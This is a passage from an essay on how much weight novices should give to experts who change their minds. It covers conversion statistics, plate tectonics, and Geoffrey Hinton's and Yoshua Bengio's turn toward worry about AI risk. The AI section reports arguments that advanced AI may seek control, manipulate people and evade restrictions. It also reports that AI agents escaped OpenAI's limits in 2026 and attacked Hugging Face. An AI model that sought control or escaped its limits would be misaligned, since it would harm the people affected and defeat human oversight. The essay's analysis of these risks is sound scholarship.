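Fashion and pressure to conform often move a field in one direction. Woodard mentions the apparent decline of Marxism among academics, many of whom may have become liberals in the tradition of John Rawls. When philosophers discussed this online, one commenter mocked the idea that 50 famous philosophers used to think A and now think B, "Therefore, A was refuted." The commenter is right that 50 conversions are not an argument against Marxism. They might still be useful evidence for a novice who can't judge the arguments, but only if the 50 did not simply follow one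 another.

A field can also appear to move because people begin to voice a view they already held. In such a preference cascade, each person who speaks makes it easier for others to do so. Woodard thinks this may partly explain the recent backlash in the United States against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, but that growing support for same-sex marriage arguably reflects real changes of belief. Both can happen at once, because some people who hear others question something in public may reconsider it for the first time.

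Institutions can also remove people who hold a view. Woodard gives the example of Marxists who lost their jobs during the McCarthy era. Surveys of American universities would have found fewer Marxists after that era than before it, even if none of them had changed their minds.

### Which converts people hear about

Suppose a field has two camps of 1,000 experts each, and 2% of each camp change sides in a year for no good reason. Twenty experts move in each direction, so the camps stay the same size. But newspapers find converts from the first camp more interesting and report all 20 of them, compared with only two from the second.

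A reader who assumed that the newspapers were even-handed would think that experts were leaving the first camp in large numbers. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least 20 out of 22 would leave the first camp would be only about 1 in 16,500. The reader would be right to reject chance as an explanation for the imbalance in the reports, but the imbalance comes from the newspapers' choice of stories.

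Campaigners have an even stronger reason to be selective. Woodard observes that converts are especially persuasive because they seem to have thought hard and to know both sides from the inside, which makes the role attractive to people who want to manipulate an audience. An organization that wants to discredit a view can search a large field for the few experts who have abandoned it and leave out those who have adopted it.

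### Joining a consensus and leaving one

Most disputes that a novice hears about have camps of unequal size. Suppose that 900 experts accept a claim and 100 reject it. In any given year, an expert who is wrong has a 4% chance of changing sides, and an expert who is right has a 1% chance. These numbers are invented to represent a field in which experts are more likely to change sides when they are wrong.

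| Changes in one year | If the consensus is right | If the consensus is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who leave the consensus | 9 | 36 |
| Experts who join the consensus | 4 | 1 |

Even when the consensus is right, more than twice as many experts leave it as join it, because nine times as many experts are inside it as outside. Woodard defines asymmetric migration by the number of people who move in each direction, and by that measure this field is moving away from the truth. Comparing the proportion of each camp that moves is safer. At these rates, a correct consensus would shrink until 800 of the 1,000 experts accepted it and then stay there, with eight people leaving and eight joining every year. A field can therefore be healthy even if some of its experts convert to dissent every year.

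Suppose a listener has followed one member of the majority for years and learns that the expert has become a dissenter. Her change is four times as likely if the consensus is wrong as if it is right, so if the listener was 95% confident in the consensus, that confidence should fall to about 83%. Her change is evidence for her new view, but she has still probably replaced a true belief with a false one. If one of the 100 dissenters had joined the majority instead, the listener's confidence would have risen to almost 99%, and that dissenter would almost certainly have corrected a mistake.

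The listener learns much less if he has heard of the expert only because she left the consensus. Someone will leave a group of 900 in almost any year, whether the group is right or wrong, so a report that someone has left is almost no evidence either way. A report that some dissenter has joined the majority is slightly stronger evidence, since in this example the chance that at least one will join in a year is 98% if the consensus is right and 63% if it is wrong.

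People may also join a majority because agreeing with it is comfortable. Suppose this adds three percentage points to every dissenter's chance of joining, whether or not the consensus is right. That chance is then 7% if the consensus is right and 4% if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.75. Pressure to conform can't explain why someone leaves the majority, so it doesn't weaken a departure as evidence in this way. But some experts may leave because dissent brings them attention.

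### Muller and Loeb

The physicist Richard Muller, a former climate sceptic, joined a consensus when he accepted human-caused warming, as he explained in a 2012 New York Times essay. Bennington thinks Muller's conversion is likely to be significant evidence for a novice.

His conversion adds to the case for human-caused warming only if he examined the evidence himself instead of deferring to his colleagues. If he did, he was also less likely than most to let sympathy for the result lead him to overlook a flaw in the data.

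Muller's change of view reflects less well on him than the story of a sceptic persuaded by evidence suggests. Most specialists had already reached the conclusion he accepted in 2012, so they had avoided his error. As with Ann and Ben, how much his correction should raise a listener's trust in him depends on whether the listener had already counted that error against him.

The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb disagrees with the consensus. According to Bennington, Loeb says he is open to evidence but has not found a better explanation of the data than an alien craft. Bennington thinks Loeb's opinion on this counts for more than a layperson's because Loeb is an expert in the relevant field. Bennington also treats conversion as a matter of degree, so Loeb can serve as an example even if he only became more confident in something he had always thought possible.

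An expert's opinion can be evidence for a claim and still leave the claim improbable. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the object is an alien craft, and that an astronomer like Loeb is four times as likely to endorse the idea if it is true as if it is false. Loeb's endorsement should then raise the listener's estimate to about 0.4%. The listener can believe that Loeb is sincere and still think he is almost certainly wrong. Bennington points out that misjudging such a case could be expensive, since a leading scientist's endorsement might persuade a government to fund a search.

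A listener who doubts this claim should also doubt Loeb if he says another unusual object is artificial, but has little reason to doubt his calculations when other astronomers have checked them.

Bennington still allows for rare exceptions, such as the case of Rheticus, in which novices should defer to a convert who goes against the consensus. This advice is good only if experts who leave a consensus sometimes reach the correct view before their colleagues do, and their colleagues are capable of reaching it later.

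### Planck's principle and continental drift

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents, but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up that is familiar with it. If he was right, a novice can learn little from a field's movement about what experienced scientists conclude when they reconsider the evidence, because few of them ever do. An older scientist who did convert would be a rare exception.

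Planck's principle is historians' name for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) write in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that this idea has received little support whenever researchers have tested it. When David Hull and two colleagues studied British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, they found that age made no difference to how quickly most converts accepted it. But the few who held out after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it.

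Planck's own experience was also a poor example. In a 1988 study of age and scientific change, Peter Messeri estimated that Planck's work on heat was generally accepted little more than ten years after his first unsuccessful attempts to gain recognition for it. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of his main opponents, was only five years older than he was. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win the argument, was 14 years older.

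Messeri's study mainly concerned plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large plates that slowly move. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents were once joined and had drifted apart, but most geologists rejected the idea. In the 1950s, more sensitive magnetometers let researchers measure the faint magnetism of ancient rocks, which preserves the direction of the earth's magnetic field at the time the rocks formed. The results revived interest in drift. The British geophysicist Keith Runcorn came to accept it, but according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, his conversion did not persuade the field.

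Evidence from the sea floor finally persuaded earth scientists in the 1960s that continents move. Maurice Ewing's group at the Lamont Geological Observatory at first argued that the magnetic data were unreliable, then changed their minds in 1966 and 1967. The physicist James Trefil writes that once the data became overwhelming, earth scientists gave up their belief in fixed continents in less than five years.

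Deaths and retirements can't explain a change that fast. If 3% of a field's members leave every year and all their replacements hold the new view, only about 14% of the field will hold it after five years, and 46% after 20 years. Most of the earth scientists who accepted plate tectonics must therefore have changed their minds. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concludes from the rapid acceptance of plate tectonics, and of Darwin's and Antoine Lavoisier's ideas, that the vast majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good.

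Messeri found that older scientists were the first to do research that assumed moving continents. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to determine when each began. Those who had begun by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, and those who began in 1964 were 23 years further on. The difference narrowed once opinion began to shift in 1966, then reversed.

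His explanation is that accepting a heretical theory carries professional risks, which senior scientists are in a safer position to take. Once the theory is respectable, those risks mostly disappear and younger scientists adopt it faster. This complicates the earlier argument that a veteran has more to lose than a newcomer by changing course. Veterans may find it more embarrassing to contradict their published work, but a secure job protects them from some of the consequences.

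It therefore matters when an expert converted. An earth scientist who accepted moving continents in 1962 had to judge disputed evidence while most colleagues disagreed, but one who accepted them in 1970 could have simply followed everyone else. Xavier Le Pichon, a geophysicist who took part, says in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that the field adopted the theory en masse before anyone had demonstrated it. Pellegrini, who has studied the debate, notes that some scientists supported continental drift without knowing the literature, while others continued to deny it even after plate tectonics. The early converts and most of the late ones were right, but the early ones gave listeners more reason to trust their judgement on other questions in the field.

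The sceptics had some reason to doubt Wegener. Trefil points out that the theory that won was not Wegener's, which had no adequate mechanism for moving continents and made some claims that turned out to be false. A geologist who rejected Wegener in 1930 and accepted plate tectonics in 1967 may have judged the evidence well both times. According to *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the American science education organization NCSE, some sceptics changed their minds gradually, one geological period at a time.

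Early attitudes toward drift also depended on local geology, according to *On the origin of continents* in the magazine Works in Progress, which follows the historian Henry Frankel. Geologists had no standard way of taking notes, and two who visited the same site could return with very different ones. Most therefore accepted work only from people they trusted or about areas they knew well. Drift had relatively more supporters among earth scientists in Europe's colonies and former colonies than in Europe. NCSE describes Americans as the most hostile, partly because few North American geologists did research in the Southern Hemisphere. A novice in the United States who counted local experts would have found a stronger consensus against drift than the worldwide evidence justified.

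These histories also have a selection problem. Historians study how quickly scientists accepted plate tectonics and evolution because both theories succeeded. Such studies would miss any true theory that scientists resisted until it was forgotten, as well as the many eminent scientists who left a consensus for an idea that soon failed. Runcorn's example shows that a lone convert can be right, but not how often this happens.

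### When a leading scientist dies

Planck's principle describes ordinary research better than it describes scientific revolutions. Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. Using software that groups articles by topic, they identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

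After a star's death, former co-authors published about 21% fewer articles in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and other scientists published about 9% more. These newcomers' extra articles were disproportionately important, as measured by citations. The number in the top 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not grow. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, and they worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different earlier research.

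Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had excluded outsiders by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long."

The study counts articles, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The stars might have welcomed the newcomers' ideas, and the former co-authors may have published less because they lost a collaborator rather than because their ideas were refuted. But the results suggest that a subfield can look more united than it is. While the star is alive, some researchers who would have taken the subfield in another direction work elsewhere, so a novice who counts its experts will miss them.

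This makes an eminent expert's change of mind hard to interpret when others follow. Suppose the leader of a subfield gives up its central theory and 30 colleagues do the same within a year. If they are deferring to the leader, their agreement adds no evidence, like that of Goldman's disciples. But they may have independently doubted the theory for years and kept quiet until the leader's announcement made it safe to speak. A novice can look for signs of doubt from before the announcement, such as cautious wording in the colleagues' papers or a move to other topics.

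### Philosophers who rarely move

Some fields have no strong consensus for an expert to join or leave. Bennington thinks philosophers have expertise, for example about which arguments people have made, but that there is less reason to defer to them where they disagree widely. If so, one philosopher's change of view would also be weaker evidence than one physicist's.

But such conversions may be rare. The philosopher Sam Coleman (2017) suspects from experience that professional philosophers change their minds somewhat less than other people. Students change theirs constantly, he says, because each new paper seems unanswerable. Professionals have usually heard a similar argument before and decided why it fails. Even an argument that is new to them has to overcome a worldview they have carefully built. He adds that many philosophers have a professional stake in keeping the views they are known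 for.

If Coleman is right, most philosophers settle into their positions before anyone regards them as experts. The number of experts on each side may then be better evidence of what beliefs people brought to the field than of which side has the better arguments. For example, many philosophers of religion believe in God. The arguments may have convinced them, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. To find out which, a novice would need to know what these philosophers believed when they started and how many have since changed their minds in each direction.

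Coleman's example of a philosopher who did change is Frank Jackson. In 1982 Jackson devised the knowledge argument against physicalism, the view that the world consists only of matter as physics describes it. The argument became very influential, but in the 1990s Jackson came to accept physicalism, and Coleman says Jackson now spends much of his time explaining why he thinks his argument was mistaken. He gave up the view that had made him famous, which is some evidence of honesty. It is also why people remember his conversion, while a philosopher who quietly moved the other way in the same years might have gone unnoticed.

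## Hinton and Bengio on the risks of AI

Hinton decided that neural networks learned better than he had believed, and that this made them dangerous. He never gave up on them, whereas Frank Jackson came to think that the argument that made him famous was mistaken.

### What Hinton changed his mind about

For much of his career, Hinton thought neural networks were inferior to the brain and hoped that improving them would show how the brain works. In May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had changed his mind completely over the previous few months. He now thought the networks probably learned differently from the brain, and perhaps much better.

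Hinton's first reason was that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, seemed to store far more knowledge per connection than a human brain. Such a model had about a trillion connections at the time, and a brain has about 100 trillion. Yet he guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. On those rough figures, it stored 100,000 times as much per connection. He credited backpropagation, a procedure he had helped to popularize in the 1980s, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors.

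Digital networks can also share what they learn. Engineers can run 10,000 identical copies of a network, give each copy different data, average the resulting adjustments, and apply that average to every copy. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so someone who has learned quantum mechanics has to explain it slowly to everyone else. Hinton compared a doctor who has seen 1,000 patients with one who has seen 100 million and noticed patterns the first could never see.

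GPT-4's reasoning also surprised Hinton. He told it that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint faded to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. Its answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow.

Hinton feared that systems much more intelligent than people would be hard to control. Someone who gives a system a goal may also let it choose subgoals, and gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. Fortune reported that he warned a conference that such systems would learn from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people.

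Years before 2023, Hinton already doubted that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. When a journalist asked him whether people could control an AI, he compared the question to asking whether a child can control its parents, and said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of AI, asked him why he did the research, and Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". In 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of how soon machines more intelligent than people would arrive.

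Even that change is hard to measure. On 25 March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 years or less. In the New York Times on 1 May, he gave his old estimate as 30 to 50 years or more. Two days later he predicted 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". In five weeks, his account of his old estimate had moved further from his new one. He also told CBS that he couldn't completely rule out general-purpose AI within five years, although a few years before he would have said "no way". That suggests his earlier range of dates had been too narrow as well as too late.

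### Two estimates of one risk

Hinton has given two figures for the chance that AI will destroy humanity. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%, but doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. His public figure of 10 to 20% is meant to account for the opinions of everyone he knows. TechSpot quotes him calling that figure "just a wild guess".

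Hinton usually publishes an estimate of 10 to 20% for the risk from AI, which he has adjusted to account for his colleagues' views, although Gregory Lewis advises experts to publish their own reading of the evidence. A listener who averaged Hinton's figure with his colleagues' estimates would count their views twice, as in the example of Adam, Beatrice and Charlie.

The gap doesn't suggest that Hinton is dishonest, since he explained it publicly, and his usual figure makes him sound less alarmed than he is. But the people he knows are not a representative sample of experts, so his impression of their views is not a reliable guide to the opinion of the field. The higher figure is the better guide to how Hinton himself reads the evidence.

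Hinton's own figure may also partly reflect his temperament. He told MIT Technology Review that whether people expect superintelligence to be good or bad depends very much on whether they are optimists or pessimists, and that he was "mildly depressed". Yoshua Bengio, in Fortune, described Hinton as rather pessimistic and himself as more optimistic.

### Bengio's change of view

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. He shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He had already warned for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data when, in spring 2023, he signed an open letter with other researchers and business leaders calling for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4.

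On 5 April 2023, Bengio explained why he had signed the letter. He said that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and his opinion had changed, and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year before. *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes the remark.

A month later Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. But his main concern then was that people would use AI systems to carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation, and destabilize democracies. This was closer to his older worries than to Hinton's fear that machines would take control, so his view at first changed less than Hinton's.

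Bengio went further in another statement from 2023, which If Anyone Builds It also quotes. He said that nobody knew how much time was left before AI became really dangerous. For weeks he had been asking people to convince him that he needn't worry, because he would be much happier if they did, but nobody had succeeded. Joshua DiPaolo would call him a reluctant convert, although listeners have only Bengio's word for how much he wanted to be wrong.

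### How new the evidence was

Whether these changes should raise trust depends first on whether strong new evidence had appeared. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new, and anybody could try them. Hinton also had evidence from his own laboratory. In 2022 he had proposed the forward-forward algorithm, a learning method he hoped was closer to how the brain learns. According to a comment under the forum post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he later told the University of Toronto that working on it had made him realize backpropagation would beat any method inspired by the brain. If so, he accepted a disappointing result from his own project and gave up an assumption that had guided his career.

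Other parts of Hinton's argument relied on facts he had long known. Engineers had trained copies of a network in parallel for years before 2023, and he had doubted even earlier that people could control a more intelligent machine. This fits the pattern Joe Carlsmith noticed, in which people become much more worried when they see a capable system, although they could have worked out the danger beforehand. Hinton and Bengio have a partial defence, because both said the speed of progress had surprised them, and people who thought such systems were decades away had less reason to worry in 2020.

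But their surprise also means their earlier forecasts were poor. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* says they shared this failure with almost everyone, and concludes that nobody is a real expert on the future course of AI.

The earlier model can give a rough size for the effect, though its numbers are invented. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that strong new evidence had appeared. The change of view alone would raise the expected accuracy of the expert's other claims from 72.5% to about 76%. If the listener also learns from the change that the old view was wrong, and assumes that unresponsive experts make such errors 2.25 times as often as responsive ones, the expected accuracy is only about 73%. Because most of the field made the same error, the right figure is between 73% and 76%.

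### What the two men stood to lose

Hinton resigned from Google after more than a decade there, but he gave up much less by changing his view than a researcher in mid-career would have. He told MIT Technology Review that he was 75, that his memory and his programming were getting worse, and that it was time to retire.

Margaret Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press, in a report that Fortune carried, that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power, especially after Google forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models. Google later forced out Mitchell too. Mitchell also thought Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and other present harms to worry about something further off.

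Hinton told CNN that Gebru and Mitchell's concerns were different from his and not as "existentially serious", and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He could not have warned in 2020 about a danger that he began to take seriously only in 2022 or 2023, so his silence then is not evidence that he hid his fears. But Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs, while Hinton spoke after leaving his, so their conduct is better evidence of the commitment that Shields describes.

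Hinton has also gained attention. One commenter on the forum post *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* recalls him saying that he gives interviews because it is the best way he can help, and because he likes seeing himself on television. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) Another commenter considers whether he might be talking up the technology to protect his Google shares, but finds that unconvincing and is only guessing that he has any.

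Hinton's known investments would, if anything, have discouraged his warnings. He had put money into Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, complained in 2023 that talk of extinction was "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Hinton's warnings were therefore unwelcome to a business he partly owned. He also told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, and Shields counts losing that kind of pride as a disadvantage.

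Hinton's reputation has survived his warnings so far. The Nobel committee awarded him a share of the physics prize in 2024, more than a year after he began to warn the public. Still, a profile in Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Weiß er etwas, das wir nicht wissen?* ("Does he know something we don't?"), describes him as putting his reputation at risk. If he turns out to be badly wrong, people may remember him for the warnings as well as for his work on neural networks.

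Bengio is the only one of the three prizewinners who had not taken a job with a large technology company, so he had no salary from one to lose by warning about AI. His change of view is weaker evidence of sacrifice than a mid-career resignation would be, but listeners also have less reason to suspect his motives.

The two changes are not fully independent. LeCun did research in Hinton's group after his doctorate, Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, and all three have known one another's work for decades. Bengio explained his signature almost four weeks before Hinton's resignation became news, so he wasn't simply following that announcement. More likely, both men reacted to the same few systems. A listener can treat them as two experts who judged the same evidence, which should count for more than one expert's judgment but less than two independent discoveries.

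### Where they stood in late 2026

Neither Hinton nor Bengio has returned to his earlier view since their 2023 statements. When asked in December 2025 whether he was more or less worried than when he left Google, Hinton said "probably more worried", because AI had progressed even faster than he expected (Fortune, 2025). Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton repeated his 2023 argument at a September 2026 briefing for US senators, saying that AI systems may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people, even if nobody intends harm.

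Hinton has become more specific about remedies. In 2023 he said he was not sure there was a solution. In an October 2026 lecture in Vienna, he recommended regulation, carefully selected training data and efforts to make AI systems care about people, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026). In November, Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026) reported that Hinton was pleased that the AI company Anthropic was warning people about its own technology.

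On 13 October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. Hinton had not signed the 2023 pause letter. He told CNN at the time that researchers in China wouldn't stop if Americans did, and that it would be hard to verify whether anyone had stopped. But he had also said that the United States and China might agree on preventing an AI takeover because a takeover would be bad for both, so signing the new letter was consistent with his earlier statements.

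Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's record on a New York Times podcast in September. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "All of his predictions have been wrong." *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang called warnings of doom hurtful. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (Geo.tv, 2026) quotes him as also saying that a claim is not scientific just because a scientist makes it.

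Huang is right that Hinton's figure of 10 to 20% is not a scientific result. Hinton himself has called it a guess, and told CNN that nobody could accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed. That also applies to Huang's claim that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. Huang's company also sells the chips that AI developers use.

Hinton told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing. This makes his claim hard to test. If he gives catastrophe a 15% chance and it never happens, his Brier score is 0.0225, which is excellent. If it does happen, there may be no survivors to score the forecast. Listeners therefore have to judge him by his other claims.

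### The prediction about radiologists

The best known of those claims is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training them. He thought it obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), he said he had predicted that in about five years radiologists would no longer be reading scans.

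Radiologists still read scans ten years after Hinton's prediction. In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Cantrill (2026) considers the prediction unequivocally wrong. He thinks Hinton understood the software but not the radiologist's job, which includes much more than interpreting images. A commenter on another forum adds that some radiologists use images to guide operations, which is much harder to automate.

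Hinton's remark combined a claim about software with a claim about a profession, and he still defends the first. In heise online's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that AI is much better at interpreting CT scans and X-rays. But he adds that AI and doctors together could detect considerably more disease, which suggests that hospitals would still need the doctors. He seems to have changed his view of how hospitals would use AI, but not his view of the technology.

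The table compares this prediction with some of Hinton's other claims.

| Hinton's claim | What it mainly depends on | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks are a promising route to AI (1980s onwards) | Computer science | Right |
| Deep learning will read scans better than radiologists (2016) | Computer science and medical trials | Hinton says it does |
| Radiologists will stop reading scans in about five years (2016) | Medicine and labour markets | Wrong |
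| AI more intelligent than people is at least 30 years away (before 2023) | Computer science, investment and engineering | Withdrawn by Hinton |
| Highly intelligent AI will find ways around restrictions (2023) | Computer science | Less advanced systems have done so |
| AI will cause mass unemployment (2026) | Labour markets | Too early to tell |

Huang's "all" is therefore an exaggeration. The economist Gans points out that few people made a thirty-year bet on neural networks and proved everyone else wrong. Hinton's 2023 claim about restrictions has also held up fairly well. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton told the Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents talking to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". Bennington counts successful new predictions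 as one sign that a convert responded to evidence. But Hinton gave no date or probability for his in 2023, so it deserves less credit than a precise forecast would.

Hinton made two clear mistakes, overestimating how quickly AI would displace radiologists and underestimating how quickly AI in general would improve. Someone who always exaggerated the power of AI would not have made the second mistake. Gans, who dates the radiologist prediction to 2017, says that Hinton did not regard it as bad news.

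The radiologist mistake matters most for Hinton's forecasts about work and hardly at all for his claims about how networks learn. Fore (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* that Hinton was predicting mass unemployment in August 2026, although he added that nobody has any idea what will happen in ten years' time. As with radiologists, he was inferring what employers will do with the software from what it can do. With the earlier model's numbers, one such error would lower the accuracy a listener expects of him from 72.5% to 67.7%. His change of mind about AI would raise it by less than one percentage point, if a fifth of the effect carries over to labour markets.

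### Whether the future of AI is their field

Cantrill's complaint is the one that Nathan Ballantyne makes about epistemic trespassers. He says that Ezra Klein, the podcast's host, repeatedly asked how Huang could disagree with pioneers like Hinton, and that Huang should have answered that Hinton's claims went far beyond his expertise. How far beyond depends on the claim. To conclude that AI may well destroy humanity, Hinton has to judge

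- how well neural networks learn;
- how soon they will surpass people;
- whether such systems would try to gain control;
- whether people could stop them.

Few people know as much as Hinton about how neural networks learn. This knowledge also helps him predict how soon AI will advance, but the pace depends on companies' spending and engineering too. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* observes that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had together led only one big paper in the previous five years, so they knew less about the details of the newest systems than the researchers building them. The post still credits them with backing neural networks when most researchers preferred other methods, and with persisting through a decade of little progress.

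Its author then reduces that credit, arguing that the pioneers chose neural networks because brains are made of neurons, but that the networks probably succeeded because they can represent data in a very large number of dimensions. A reader objected that the pioneers imitated the brain because of its abilities, and that those abilities may depend on the same kind of representation. The author replied that the pioneers had not worked this out in advance. If the author is right, Hinton's great success is weaker evidence of his foresight than it seems. In 2023 Hinton changed his mind and concluded that the networks learn well partly because they don't learn as brains do, which supports the author to some extent.

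A friend of the post's author was unmoved by arguments about AI risk until Hinton spoke out, then changed his mind sharply. The author concludes that the friend went too far, and recommends giving the three pioneers more weight than most other sources, but giving any individual expert less weight on this question than on most others. Physicists knew enough to forecast the power of an atomic bomb, and climatologists know enough to estimate how fast the earth will warm, but nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligent machines.

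Other kinds of expertise are relevant to whether such machines would try to gain control. Gans agrees that superintelligent AI is possible, but says that several steps lie between building it and human extinction. An AI might eliminate people because they compete with it for resources, but people are also a resource, and Gans doesn't find it obvious that an AI would want to destroy them.

Gans is also unsure that the public should leave AI policy to the technology's inventors. He describes a model by the economist Chad Jones in which AI might kill everyone but people can stop developing it. How much danger they should accept depends on how much they value the wealth that AI brings in the meantime. In one version, people would accept any risk of extinction below one in three in exchange for a fifty-fold increase in consumption. In another, they soon tire of extra consumption and would shut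 AI down after four or five years of rapid growth. Hinton's passenger, by contrast, gets only an ordinary bus ride for accepting the risk. Even a listener who trusts his 10% completely would need to know what people stand to gain before deciding what to do.

Hinton accepts some of these limits. He told CNN in 2023 that he was not an expert on regulation, just a scientist who had suddenly realized that these systems were getting smarter than people.

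### Why his worry might count

*Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* appeared soon after Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024. The post says that Hinton and LeCun had each changed its author's views very little, and asks whether people mention Hinton because he is good evidence or good publicity.

Most replies said that Hinton's support brought publicity. One made a useful distinction between evidence that a worry is correct and evidence that it isn't silly. Hinton has deep technical knowledge, seems sane, is very clever and has no obvious stake in frightening people, so it is hard to dismiss everyone who shares his worry about AI as ignorant or self-interested. But many worries that aren't silly turn out to be mistaken, so a listener who already took the danger seriously would learn little from his support.

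Another respondent thought that Hinton had never explained his reasoning in much depth, and that it was essentially that things might go badly if people build something much smarter than themselves without knowing how to control it. For readers who already know that argument, Hinton's change of mind is further evidence only if he knows something they don't.

In 2023, listeners had some reason to think that Hinton's alarm reflected private information. One reply suggested that he had seen unreleased models at Google, and Gans made a similar remark when Hinton resigned. That reason has weakened every year since, because he no longer works there and the public has used much more capable systems than those he could have seen.

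### LeCun and the rest of the field

Yann LeCun, a fellow prizewinner who worked for Meta in 2023, did not share Hinton and Bengio's fears. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* describes him as staunchly unconvinced that AI could pose an existential risk. His credentials are as good as theirs, so a novice can't use credentials to choose between them. His friendship with Hinton and Bengio was also not enough to make him change his view.

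In the earlier model, 48% of experts change sides after strong new evidence and 9.5% when nothing new has appeared. If the three men had decided independently, the chance that exactly two would change would be about 36% with strong new evidence and 2.5% without it. Their split therefore suggests that something important had happened. But it may only have been faster progress than anyone expected, which LeCun could accept while still thinking that people could control the result.

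LeCun's unchanged view counts against him only if he failed to consider the evidence. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that those who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument. Yudkowsky is a party to the dispute, so LeCun's replies are worth reading directly. LeCun's job at Meta gave him a reason to favour optimism, though Hinton's job at Google gave him the same reason until he changed his mind.

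The supplement also argues that such disagreement is a sign of an immature field. It contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, where nearly every scientist would have agreed that nuclear war could cause a global catastrophe. In most fields immaturity is reassuring, because people can't build a dangerous technology they don't understand. The supplement treats AI as an exception, since companies can produce increasingly capable systems without understanding how they work. If this is right, a novice should give less weight to every expert's confidence, including LeCun's and Hinton's.

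It is harder to establish whether other researchers moved in the same direction. More than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and about 400 scientists signed the letter of October 2026. The two texts asked for different things, and neither list shows how many people refused to sign or how many signers had always been worried. When the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in May 2023 that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilization was "baloney", Hinton replied that most people had once thought the earth was flat. He did not claim that most researchers had come to agree with him.

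A commenter in the 2024 forum discussion put the median AI scientist's estimate of the risk at about 5 to 10%. If that is roughly right, the typical researcher takes the danger seriously but is much less worried than Hinton is privately. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts, and three said no. This is very weak evidence about the field's views, because even if researchers were evenly divided, at least three of five chosen at random would say no half the time.

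To find out whether other AI researchers became more worried when Hinton and Bengio did, someone would have to ask the same researchers the same question before and after 2023. The answers would also identify researchers who had become less worried, who are not asked to sign petitions and are unlikely to make the news. Without those answers, the two men's fame is not a reason to think that most of their colleagues have changed their minds too.

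## Weighing an expert's earlier views against the later ones

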